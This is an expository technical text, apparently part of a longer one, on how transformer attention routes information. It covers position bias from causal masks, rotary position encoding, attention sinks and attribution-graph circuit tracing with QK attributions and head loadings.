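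Under these assumptions, the first token's share of the total weight approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows. Going backwards through the layers, at least a fraction ε of the weight at every other position passes to position 1 in each layer. That weight stays there because position 1 can attend only to itself. The content of the prompt affects only how fast the share approaches 1.

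Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find one of eight labelled items, with the correct item equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. Real language models are much deeper, yet the first token does not dominate completely. Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out residual connections, which let a vector pass through a layer without mixing. Two later studies include them.

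Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat each layer as a mixture, with a share λ from attention and 1 − λ from the residual stream. They prove that the mask shifts weight towards early tokens as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections shift it towards recent ones. If λ has the same positive value in every layer, the weight still eventually collapses onto the first token. Residual connections prevent this only if λ shrinks fast enough with depth for its sum over infinitely many layers to stay finite. Real models have a limited number of layers, so it matters more how far the collapse has got by the last one.

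Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and predicted how much each position influences the output on average. They compared the predictions with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each token's embedding alters the probability of the predicted token. The distance between predicted and measured influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and text collection. It was 0.62 when the predictions used attention alone and 0.60 when λ was fixed at one half. Both predicted and measured influence were often greater at the two ends of the prompt than in the middle. For five of the models, the predicted attention pattern depended only on the mask and a fixed preference for nearby tokens, not on the text. These results are averages over many prompts, and the attention pattern of any one prompt can differ from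 them.

Chowdhury found the U shape in a 24-layer model before any training. The first tokens benefit from many routes and the last from the residual stream, while tokens in the middle have neither advantage. After training, the U shape remained but had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents in the prompt, so training had evidently added routes that depend on the text.

This result does not by itself establish why language models often retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Chowdhury cautions, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues, that the measurements were of influence and not accuracy. Huan and Yuan state in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) that they have not proved that masks and residual connections always produce the problem. Training data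 can also matter. In Wu and colleagues' networks, which had no residual connections, accuracy was lowest in the middle only if the correct item had been at the beginning or the end during training.

### How a model can infer position from the mask

Without a mask or position encodings, shuffling the input tokens shuffles attention's output vectors in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same vector at "bites". With a causal mask, the two vectors can differ because "bites" can attend to "dog" but not "man" in the first sentence, and to "man" but not "dog" in the second.

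With one layer, the causal mask alone can't give the last token of a prompt the order of the earlier tokens, because the last token can attend to all of them whatever their order. After the first layer, however, the vectors at the earlier tokens can depend on that order, because each token could attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A head in the second layer can use this difference.

A model could use the causal mask to work out absolute positions. Suppose a head attends equally to all permitted tokens and copies the value 1 from a special token at the start of the prompt and 0 from every other token. It then writes the average of these values, which is 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and so on. The scheme needs the special token because if all the tokens in a prompt were identical, the average would be the same at every position, and the model could not infer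 position from the mask.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that causally masked models without positional encodings performed nearly as well as standard ones. They also recovered tokens' absolute positions from vectors throughout the network, and conjectured that models estimate position from how many tokens each position can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes that the information lies in the similarity between vectors at nearby positions. This is plausible for heads that average over many tokens, since the averages at positions 10 and 11 share ten tokens.

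Wu and colleagues doubt that the mask works like a position encoding. They trained two-layer networks on sequences in which the correct item was always either first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both places, but those with only the mask learned to favour just the first. This suggests that the mask creates a bias towards the start rather than providing general information about position. Their networks were far simpler than Haviv and colleagues' language models, so the two results do not contradict each other. Also, recovering positions from a model's vectors does not prove that the model uses them.

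### Sliding windows

Some models, such as Mistral 7B, narrow the mask to save computation. With a sliding window of w tokens, a head can attend only to its own token and the w − 1 before it, so information can move at most w − 1 positions per layer. *LT2* (2026) proves by induction that after L layers a position can depend on inputs up to L(w − 1) positions back. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that a window of w tokens spans only w − 1 steps, so the reach of Lw given in some papers is too high.

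In the example with ten tokens, a window of four reduces the permitted links per head from 55 to 34. Position 1 is nine steps from position 10, so information needs at least three layers to cover the distance, and with only two, nothing at position 1 could affect the prediction. With exactly three layers, the window reduces the routes from position 1 to position 10 from 55 to one, which passes through positions 4 and 7. It leaves 12 of the 21 routes from position 5 and all three from position 9.

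The formula gives the maximum reach. In practice, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the reach grows much more slowly with depth and favours recent tokens. A route with many steps multiplies many attention weights, and the product is often very small.

Moving the window past the start of a text causes another problem, because many heads use the first few tokens as attention sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes how performance drops drastically when those tokens leave the window. It also describes a remedy that keeps the first four tokens permanently available alongside the most recent w − 4. This restores direct links from the start of the text to every later position, but it does not help the model retain information from the middle, because the first four tokens cannot attend to anything after them and so carry no information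 about it.

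## How position encodings and fixed-pattern heads shape the routes

The causal mask excludes later tokens but treats earlier ones alike. A head that attends to the previous token, or to the most recent of several matching names, also needs information about position. GPT-2 supplies it by adding a position vector to each token embedding. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which adjusts the attention scores inside each head.

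### Rotary position encoding

With RoPE, a head splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, then computes the dot product as usual. If a pair turns by g radians per token, the query at position d turns by g × d and the key at position s by g × s. The angle between them changes by g × (d − s), which depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. Adding up all the pairs gives the score

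z_ds = Σ_p |q_p| |k_p| cos(φ_p + g_p (d − s))

Here |q_p| and |k_p| are the lengths of the two arrows in pair p, and φ_p is the angle between them before the rotation. These three quantities come from the vectors at the two tokens, so the score depends on both content and distance. The weights in the QK matrix stay fixed, but RoPE inserts a rotation between the matrix's two factors, which tracing methods have to account for. RoPE does not rotate the values, so it affects where the head attends but not what the head copies from a token.

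If a single pair has q = k = (1, 0) and turns by 0.5 radians per token, its score is cos(0.5 × distance), which is 1 at distance 0, 0.07 at distance 3 and −0.99 at distance 6. At distance 12 it is back to 0.96. A head with only this pair could not reliably find a matching word, because the score would depend more on the distance than on the match.

In real heads, the score sums contributions from many pairs that turn at different speeds. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, studied Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001. The fast pairs' contributions peak at different distances, so they partly cancel. The slowest pair turns by only 0.0006 radians over six tokens, so its contribution barely changes. Training makes the total steadier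 still. In every layer, Gemma's queries and keys were longest on average in the slow pairs, so these pairs influence the score most.

Barbero and colleagues show that RoPE needn't make attention fade with distance, although this is a common explanation for its success. The attention score tends to fall with distance if the query and key point the same way before rotation, but for random queries and keys its average is 0 at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score with that query is highest at exactly that distance.

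Adding filler words to a prompt can therefore change a route even if the relevant words stay the same. Suppose a head's slow pairs give "cat" a score of 3 from "it", and the pair in the example above adds its contribution. In "The cat brought toys it", "cat" is three tokens back and its score is 3.07. In "The cat brought some old wooden toys it", "cat" is six tokens back and its score is 2.01. Its weight falls to about a third relative to a token whose score has not changed (exp(−1.06) = 0.35). The three new words also take some of the attention. If they had come before "cat", the distance would have stayed the same, though heads in earlier layers could still have changed the vector at "cat" by attending to them.

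Over very long texts, even the slow pairs turn too far. Llama 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Over that length, the slowest pair would make about two full turns at the usual speed of 0.0001 radians per token, so the model slows it to about 1/500,000 radians per token. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating. In models with 2 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 4.46 to 4.44, while removing the rotation from every pair raised it to 4.86. The gain is small, but the experiment suggests that the slow pairs match content and that rotating them does not help.

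### From positional to content-matching heads

The fast pairs let a head attend by position. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head that attends from every token to itself and another that attends to the previous token, and both relied on the fast pairs. A head can attend to the previous token if all tokens have the same key and the query equals that key turned by one token's worth of rotation, so that the two line up at distance 1. With a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, the score is then proportional to cos(distance − 1). If the arrows are long enough for the score to peak at 10, the scores at distances 0 and 2 are both 5.4, and softmax gives the previous token about 100 times as much weight as either. The score would almost peak again at distance 7, because cos(6) is 0.96, but pairs with other speeds can prevent this.

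Without a position encoding, no head can always attend to the previous token. If a text consists of one repeated token, all of a head's keys are identical, so the head cannot single out any of them.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define the two ends of the range from positional to symbolic attention. A head acts positionally on a prompt if rearranging the earlier tokens' key vectors leaves the score at each position the same. It acts symbolically, or matches content, if each score moves with its key vector. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score, and so favors none of them.

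To see where real heads fall between purely positional and purely content-based attention, researchers gave a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one of them. They then swapped two blocks of the list and checked whether the attention stayed in place or moved with the text. Heads in early layers were more positional, and those in late layers matched content more. The balance also depended on the prompt. Content matching predominated when the question was about the first person on the list, and positional behaviour increased the nearer the person was to the end. A label such as "positional head" therefore describes how a head behaves on some prompts, and the same head may behave differently on others.

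Some tasks need both kinds of behaviour in one head. Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol and return the number attached to it. The head has to match the symbol and prefer the later match. Models with a single rotation speed could not solve the task, but models with two speeds could, provided one was zero and the other was not too high.

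A strongly positional head forms the same edges on every prompt. A previous-token head, for example, links each token to the next whether the text is verse, code or a list of names, while the edges of a content-matching head depend on where the matching words appear. The information carried along a positional head's edges still varies from prompt to prompt, as the induction examples showed.

An edge may also recur without affecting the answer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated the previous-token heads of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion active parameters each. On the IOI task, this lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. On a task that requires completing a range of years with a later year, it had no effect on Pythia and lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 6 points. On continuing sequences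 such as the days of the week, it lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 58 points. The heads had the same kind of attention pattern throughout, so it was not possible to tell from the pattern alone whether a task depended on them.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head that finds no match often attends to a sink, a token from which it copies only a short vector. If that vector has a length of 0.1 and the vectors from all other tokens have a length of 1, a head that places 0.95 of its attention on the sink adds a vector of length 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 at most. The head therefore hardly changes the residual stream at the destination, even though its attention pattern contains a very large weight.

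*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as it is at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. The start token has the shortest value vector of the tokens in the example, and the apostrophe has the longest.

An attention head can be active on one kind of text and nearly inactive on another. Guo et al. (2024) found such a head in Llama 2 7B, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces their plots. The head attends to many different tokens on code, but on Wikipedia text it puts nearly all its attention on the first token. It might therefore belong to a circuit for a prompt about code and be missing from one for ordinary prose.

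The causal mask makes the first token a natural sink. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to it, but it can never receive information from them. Diffusion language models have no causal mask, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that their sinks move between generation steps and often fall on masked tokens or white space. The sink token still has the smallest norm.

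Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a sink can stay easy to find whatever the prompt contains. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block in the second layer adds extreme values to a few entries of the vectors at a few tokens. The normalisation step before each later head rescales these vectors to a standard length, and the extreme entries account for nearly all of that length. The ratios between those entries are almost fixed, so the rescaled vector hardly varies between prompts. This makes the token's key almost constant, and a head can learn queries that match it. A block near the end of the model cancels the extreme values.

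Sinks are very common in large models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that placed at least 80% of their attention on the first token, averaged over the tokens of a text. These heads made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Xu reports that heads whose main pattern is attention to the first token make up 43% to 78% of heads in models with about a billion active parameters, but he uses a different criterion, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

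Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start token. In small models they trained, almost no sinks formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many formed when the texts were longer. They expected this because longer texts cause more mixing.

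The experiment with Gemma is weaker evidence than the one with text lengths, because removing the start token may have disrupted the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues found that a small model trained with a start token always in first place lost its sinks when that token was removed, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whichever token came first and reached the same loss of 2.69, so the sink does not depend on a special token.

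Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer that solves this task almost perfectly must place nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. It could otherwise output zero only by copying zero from the ordinary tokens, but then it could not compute their average at the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. A ReLU attention layer, whose weights need not add up to 1, solves the task without a sink.

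Real language models may work without heads that stay so completely silent. Sun and colleagues report that design changes can suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text. They identify the number of dimensions per head and the lengths of the training texts as the main causes of sinks. They also removed the extreme values by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained, so these values help sinks form but are not essential.

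Another design lets a head write almost nothing without attending to a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a gate multiplies the head's output by numbers that depend on the destination token and are often close to zero. Models with this gate had no sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Any measure of an edge's strength in these models has to include the gate.

An attention sink can hold information, and a head that usually attends to one may still serve another function. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that, in models that process images and text, the sink holds information about the whole input and influences the output. Xu tested OLMo on prompts that name the cities where two people live and then ask about one of them. The five heads that stood out for attending to the correct city were all sink heads by his general classification. Ablating them one at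 a time lowered accuracy by 17, 10 and 6 points for three heads, raised it by 13 points for another, and had almost no effect for the fifth. A head's average attention pattern is therefore not enough to show that it is inactive on a particular prompt.

### Replacing attention with a constant pattern

If most heads are positional or attend to a sink, a model might lose little by using the same attention pattern for every input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts. For each of six tasks, they then trained a small classifier on the model's vectors without training the model itself.

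With all heads replaced, scores fell by 8% on average. Replacing only the half that depended least on the input made almost no difference. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, which helps explain why constant patterns worked so well. The average drop hides large differences between tasks, though, as the results for the smaller version of RoBERTa show:

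| Task | Original attention | Averaged attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

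The scores use different scales, so they are best compared within a row. The last column shows how much each task depends on attention. Finding names depends on it heavily, but a constant pattern recovers most of the benefit, probably because the neighbouring words usually provide the relevant context. The small drop on paraphrases means little, because the model loses only 0.05 even without attention. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, a constant pattern recovers only a quarter of what attention contributes.

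Models that did better before the replacement also lost more from it, which suggests that they relied more on input-dependent attention. All the models were bidirectional and only had to classify texts or words. Generating text may depend more on attention, particularly if the model must copy from a position that varies between prompts.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small left-to-right models from scratch on such tasks. In one version, they fixed the query and key weights at random values. Attention still depended on the input, because the model applied those weights to vectors that varied with the prompt. In another, called MixiT, they fixed the attention pattern itself to a random one, so every input of the same length used the same links with the same weights.

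| Task | Standard model | Random query and key weights | Random fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

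The fixed pattern failed on the first two tasks, in which the relevant token's position depends on the prompt. In the retrieval task, for example, each prompt has up to 30 pairs in random order and ends with one of the keys. In the addition task, the digits are always in the same positions, so the model can use the same links every time. Sentiment depends largely on which words a review contains, and a fixed mixture can convey much of that information.

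Both changes also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, log perplexity was 2.78 for the standard model, 3.07 with random query and key weights, and 3.73 with the fixed pattern. Most of the increase with the fixed pattern therefore came from making the pattern constant, rather than from leaving the query and key weights untrained.

Induction heads formed even when the query and key weights were frozen at random values. Training could still change the vectors those weights acted on by adjusting the embeddings, the MLP blocks and what earlier heads copied, and this was enough to make matching tokens score highly. But as the number of pairs in the retrieval task grew, accuracy fell sooner than in the standard model.

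## Tracing the graph of a single prompt

Freezing a prompt's attention patterns makes an attention-only model linear, but the MLP blocks in a full transformer remain nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing*, which researchers at Anthropic published in March 2025, therefore replaces the MLP blocks with units whose effects on each other are easier to follow. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how a model arrived at one predicted token on one prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already built linear graphs in a similar way.

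### Features as nodes

A single neuron in an MLP block often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to interpret. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a network that takes the same input as an MLP block and learns to produce the same output, while a penalty keeps most of its units at zero. These units are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word *digital*" or "about to name a sport". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

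Each feature has a fixed encoder vector, and its pre-activation is the dot product of that vector with the residual stream at a token. The feature's activation equals the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

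This shortens the graphs. In the graphs of one prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the graph misrepresents that process.

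The transcoder also reproduces the MLP outputs only approximately. When the researchers substituted it for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

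The nodes of the attribution graph are active features, token embeddings, error terms and output tokens. Every feature node belongs to a particular token position, so the graph is an effective graph in the sense used here, but with features as nodes instead of whole components. Attention heads have no nodes of their own, and the edges include their effects without showing them separately.

### Why the edges add up

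The edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_(s→t) is the effect that one unit of it has on the target's pre-activation. This effect is a sum over every linear path from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, through the residual stream and through the OV matrices of attention heads. The pre-activation of the target is then the sum of its incoming edges:

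h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)

For example, suppose a "Mary" feature at position 2 has an activation of 2, and a name-mover head carries it to the final token. At full attention, each unit of activation would add 1.5 to a "say Mary" feature there. If the head places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", w is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and the edge has a weight of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If another feature at the final token contributes 0.4 and an error term contributes 0.1, the pre-activation of "say Mary" is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3.

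Without freezing, the contributions would not add up like this, because of steps such as normalisation. Suppose two features add vectors of length 3 and 4 to the residual stream, at right angles to each other. Their total has length 5, so after normalisation to length 1 the features contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the second feature, the total has length 3 and the first feature contributes 1, even though it hasn't changed. With the denominator fixed at 5, the first feature contributes 0.6 whether or not the second is there. Freezing attention serves the same purpose. If the "Mary" feature could also raise the head's score, it would increase the weight on everything else the head copies from that token, and its effect would depend on which other features were present.

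The frozen values also make the graph specific to its prompt. On a prompt where the same head places only 0.2 of its attention on "Mary", w falls to 0.3 and the edge to 0.6, although the feature, its activation and the OV matrix are unchanged. The active features and error terms may also differ between prompts. Only the part of w that runs through the residual stream without passing through a head stays the same. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models and has to fix the denoising step as well as the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that take images as input.

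Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the sum over paths of every length is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, which the researchers group by hand.

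The method works well on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One set of paths starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts at "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either set made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other set, as expected if the two run in parallel.

Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The researchers also compared the effects of the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original. The effects were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Matching the original output on one prompt therefore does not guarantee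 that the two models compute it in the same way. The researchers kept attention fixed in their perturbation experiments on individual prompts, so they could not test whether a feature matters because it changes where a head attends.

### What frozen attention hides

The Anthropic researchers gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own first letter, but "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

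The omission is more serious for the prompt about Aunt Sally. Its graph shows that information moved from "Sally" to the final token. The model can pick out "Sally" from the earlier words because "Aunt" comes before it, but no edge represents this match. The researchers concede that earlier work on two-layer models had already explained this kind of matching, so their method may be a step backwards in this respect.

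The same problem appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It does not explain why the model took its answer from option B rather than A or C. A chemistry question with B as the right answer could produce much the same graph.

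The researchers say they chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation, and that in many other cases frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". The published examples are therefore a favourable selection, which shows that the method can explain some prompts but not how many.

Adding up the heads loses a second kind of information. Because w sums over all the paths between two features, one cannot tell from an edge whether one head carried it or several did, or whether the information passed through a chain of heads in different layers. Explaining an edge requires both kinds of information, because one has to know which head carried it before asking why that head attended where it did.

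### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues supplied both in July 2025. To break an attention score down into pairs of features, they write the vectors at the destination and source tokens as sums of features, each with an activation a and a direction v, plus a constant bias and an error term. Multiplying out the score gives

z_ds = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with a bias or an error

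where i runs over the features at the destination token and j over those at the source token. Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution. It measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the score. If 100 features are active at each token, a single head has 10,000 such pairs for a single link, so the researchers list them in order of size and examine the largest.

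In models with rotary position encoding, part of the attention score comes from positional information that is not in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can be adapted, but they ignore position in their examples.

### Giving each head its share of an edge

Knowing why a head attended to a token is useful only if that head contributed to the answer. Each head's contribution is hard to work out in a graph made with transcoders, because two features may be several layers apart. If each layer has 12 heads, information can pass through any one of them or bypass them all, which gives 13 options per layer and 13⁵ = 371,293 paths through five layers, without counting the different token positions.

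Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer. They use sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream itself into features, and draw edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in succession. Its attention-mediated part is a sum over the heads in that layer, and the share of head h, its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h v_s) · A^h_ts

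Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. The term in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV matrix maps the source feature's direction onto the target feature's. A^h_ts is the head's attention from the target's token to the source's token. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP block or directly along the residual stream.

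Suppose both activations are 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed term of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09, while a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and a bracketed term of 1 has a loading of 0.3. The second head contributes about three quarters of their combined total, although it attends much less to the source token. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and then looks up their QK attributions at the edge's two tokens.

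With this approach, edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear. A transcoder feature has a fixed encoder, so its response to a given input follows the same rule on every prompt. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream before and after an MLP block but does not replace the block, and the block's response to one feature depends on everything else at that position. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through these blocks may be hard to interpret, or may hold only for the prompt being traced. They accepted this because, in the alternatives they tried, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

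### How the model finds "Sally"

The heads that carry "Sally" to the answer match it partly as the name of an aunt or uncle, which works only because information about "Aunt" has already reached "Sally". Nearly all the strong edges carrying this information went through one group of heads, in which first-name features on the query side matched title features, such as those for "Aunt" and "Mr.", on the key side. These heads served as previous-token heads in this prompt, but they did so by matching a name with a title. If the prompt mentioned several people with titles, the heads would also need positional information to attend to the nearest title, a question the researchers left for later.

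When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from the keys of heads with high loadings, the model stopped repeating "Sally". The heads could still have copied the same information from "Sally" if they had attended to it, so the feature evidently mattered because it directed their attention there.

The intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many for the same effect. They suspect that if a head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by attending to it instead, much as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit, but they have not yet examined this in detail. If they are right, a graph of the original run leaves out heads that could have supplied the same answer, and an experiment with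 frozen attention overstates how much the model depends on the heads in the graph, because it prevents the others from compensating.

A longer name shows that one head can use several matches at once. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query-side feature for "Mary" matched a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", as in ordinary induction. Separately, the query-side and key-side features for aunt and uncle names matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt and uncle names, contributed little. If the head compared tokens along a single direction, each matching query feature would also interact with the other match's key feature, so the weak cross terms mean that the head uses at least two directions. Kamath and colleagues also found other interactions, including a general bias towards names,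 and consider even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

### Choosing an answer and checking a statement

For the multiple-choice question, a fairly small set of heads carried the edges from option B to the answer. In one of these heads, Luger and colleagues identify the main match as between a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key-side feature for a correct answer. The OV matrix then copies the option's letter. The constant bias on the query side also interacted with the correct-answer feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt is a multiple-choice question.

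Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the correct-answer features in the keys of option B's tokens while adding them to the tokens of option A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism. The repaired explanation accounts for why the model answered "B", but not for why it marked 1945 as correct. The correct-answer features seem to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the links between them.

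The method also explains a change between prompts that the original graphs could not. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes". If "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". In the graphs, the "Yes" leads back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, and the small differences between those inputs do not explain which one becomes active.

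The head loadings do explain it, because different heads carry the edge in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. The pair of yellow and banana features raises the concordance heads' attention scores for "banana" at "yellow" and lowers the discordance heads' scores. The corresponding pair at "red" has the opposite effect. When the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in these heads' queries on the yellow prompt, attention to "banana" shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No".

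The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either the banana or the sum prompts that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt.

A French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) gave a similar result. The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not show what reversed the meaning. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried these edges and that features for opposites on the query side helped direct them. When they suppressed those features, the model began to suggest "petit" and synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand" (large).

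### What the attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a token's score but not how other tokens' scores affect its attention weight. In the earlier example, the weight on "cat" differed between the prompts with "toys" and "mice", but its attributions would be the same. Kamath and colleagues have to look for important competing tokens by hand. Luger and colleagues describe a rule in which a head that scores A higher than B attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Studying one link at a time would miss this rule. They don't know how common such rules are. Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, also traces single prompts based on what makes each head attend.

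An explanation that fits one prompt may also suggest a rule that is too broad or too narrow. Luger and colleagues studied the head that links the two parts of a split year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions for individual years suggested that the head would link the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

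They also returned to a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions and looked at the ordinary texts where it is most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to attend more generally to content that earlier layers had marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a review, and to copy it. Its role on the war question was probably a special case of this behavior, but they could not state the general rule precisely enough to test it.

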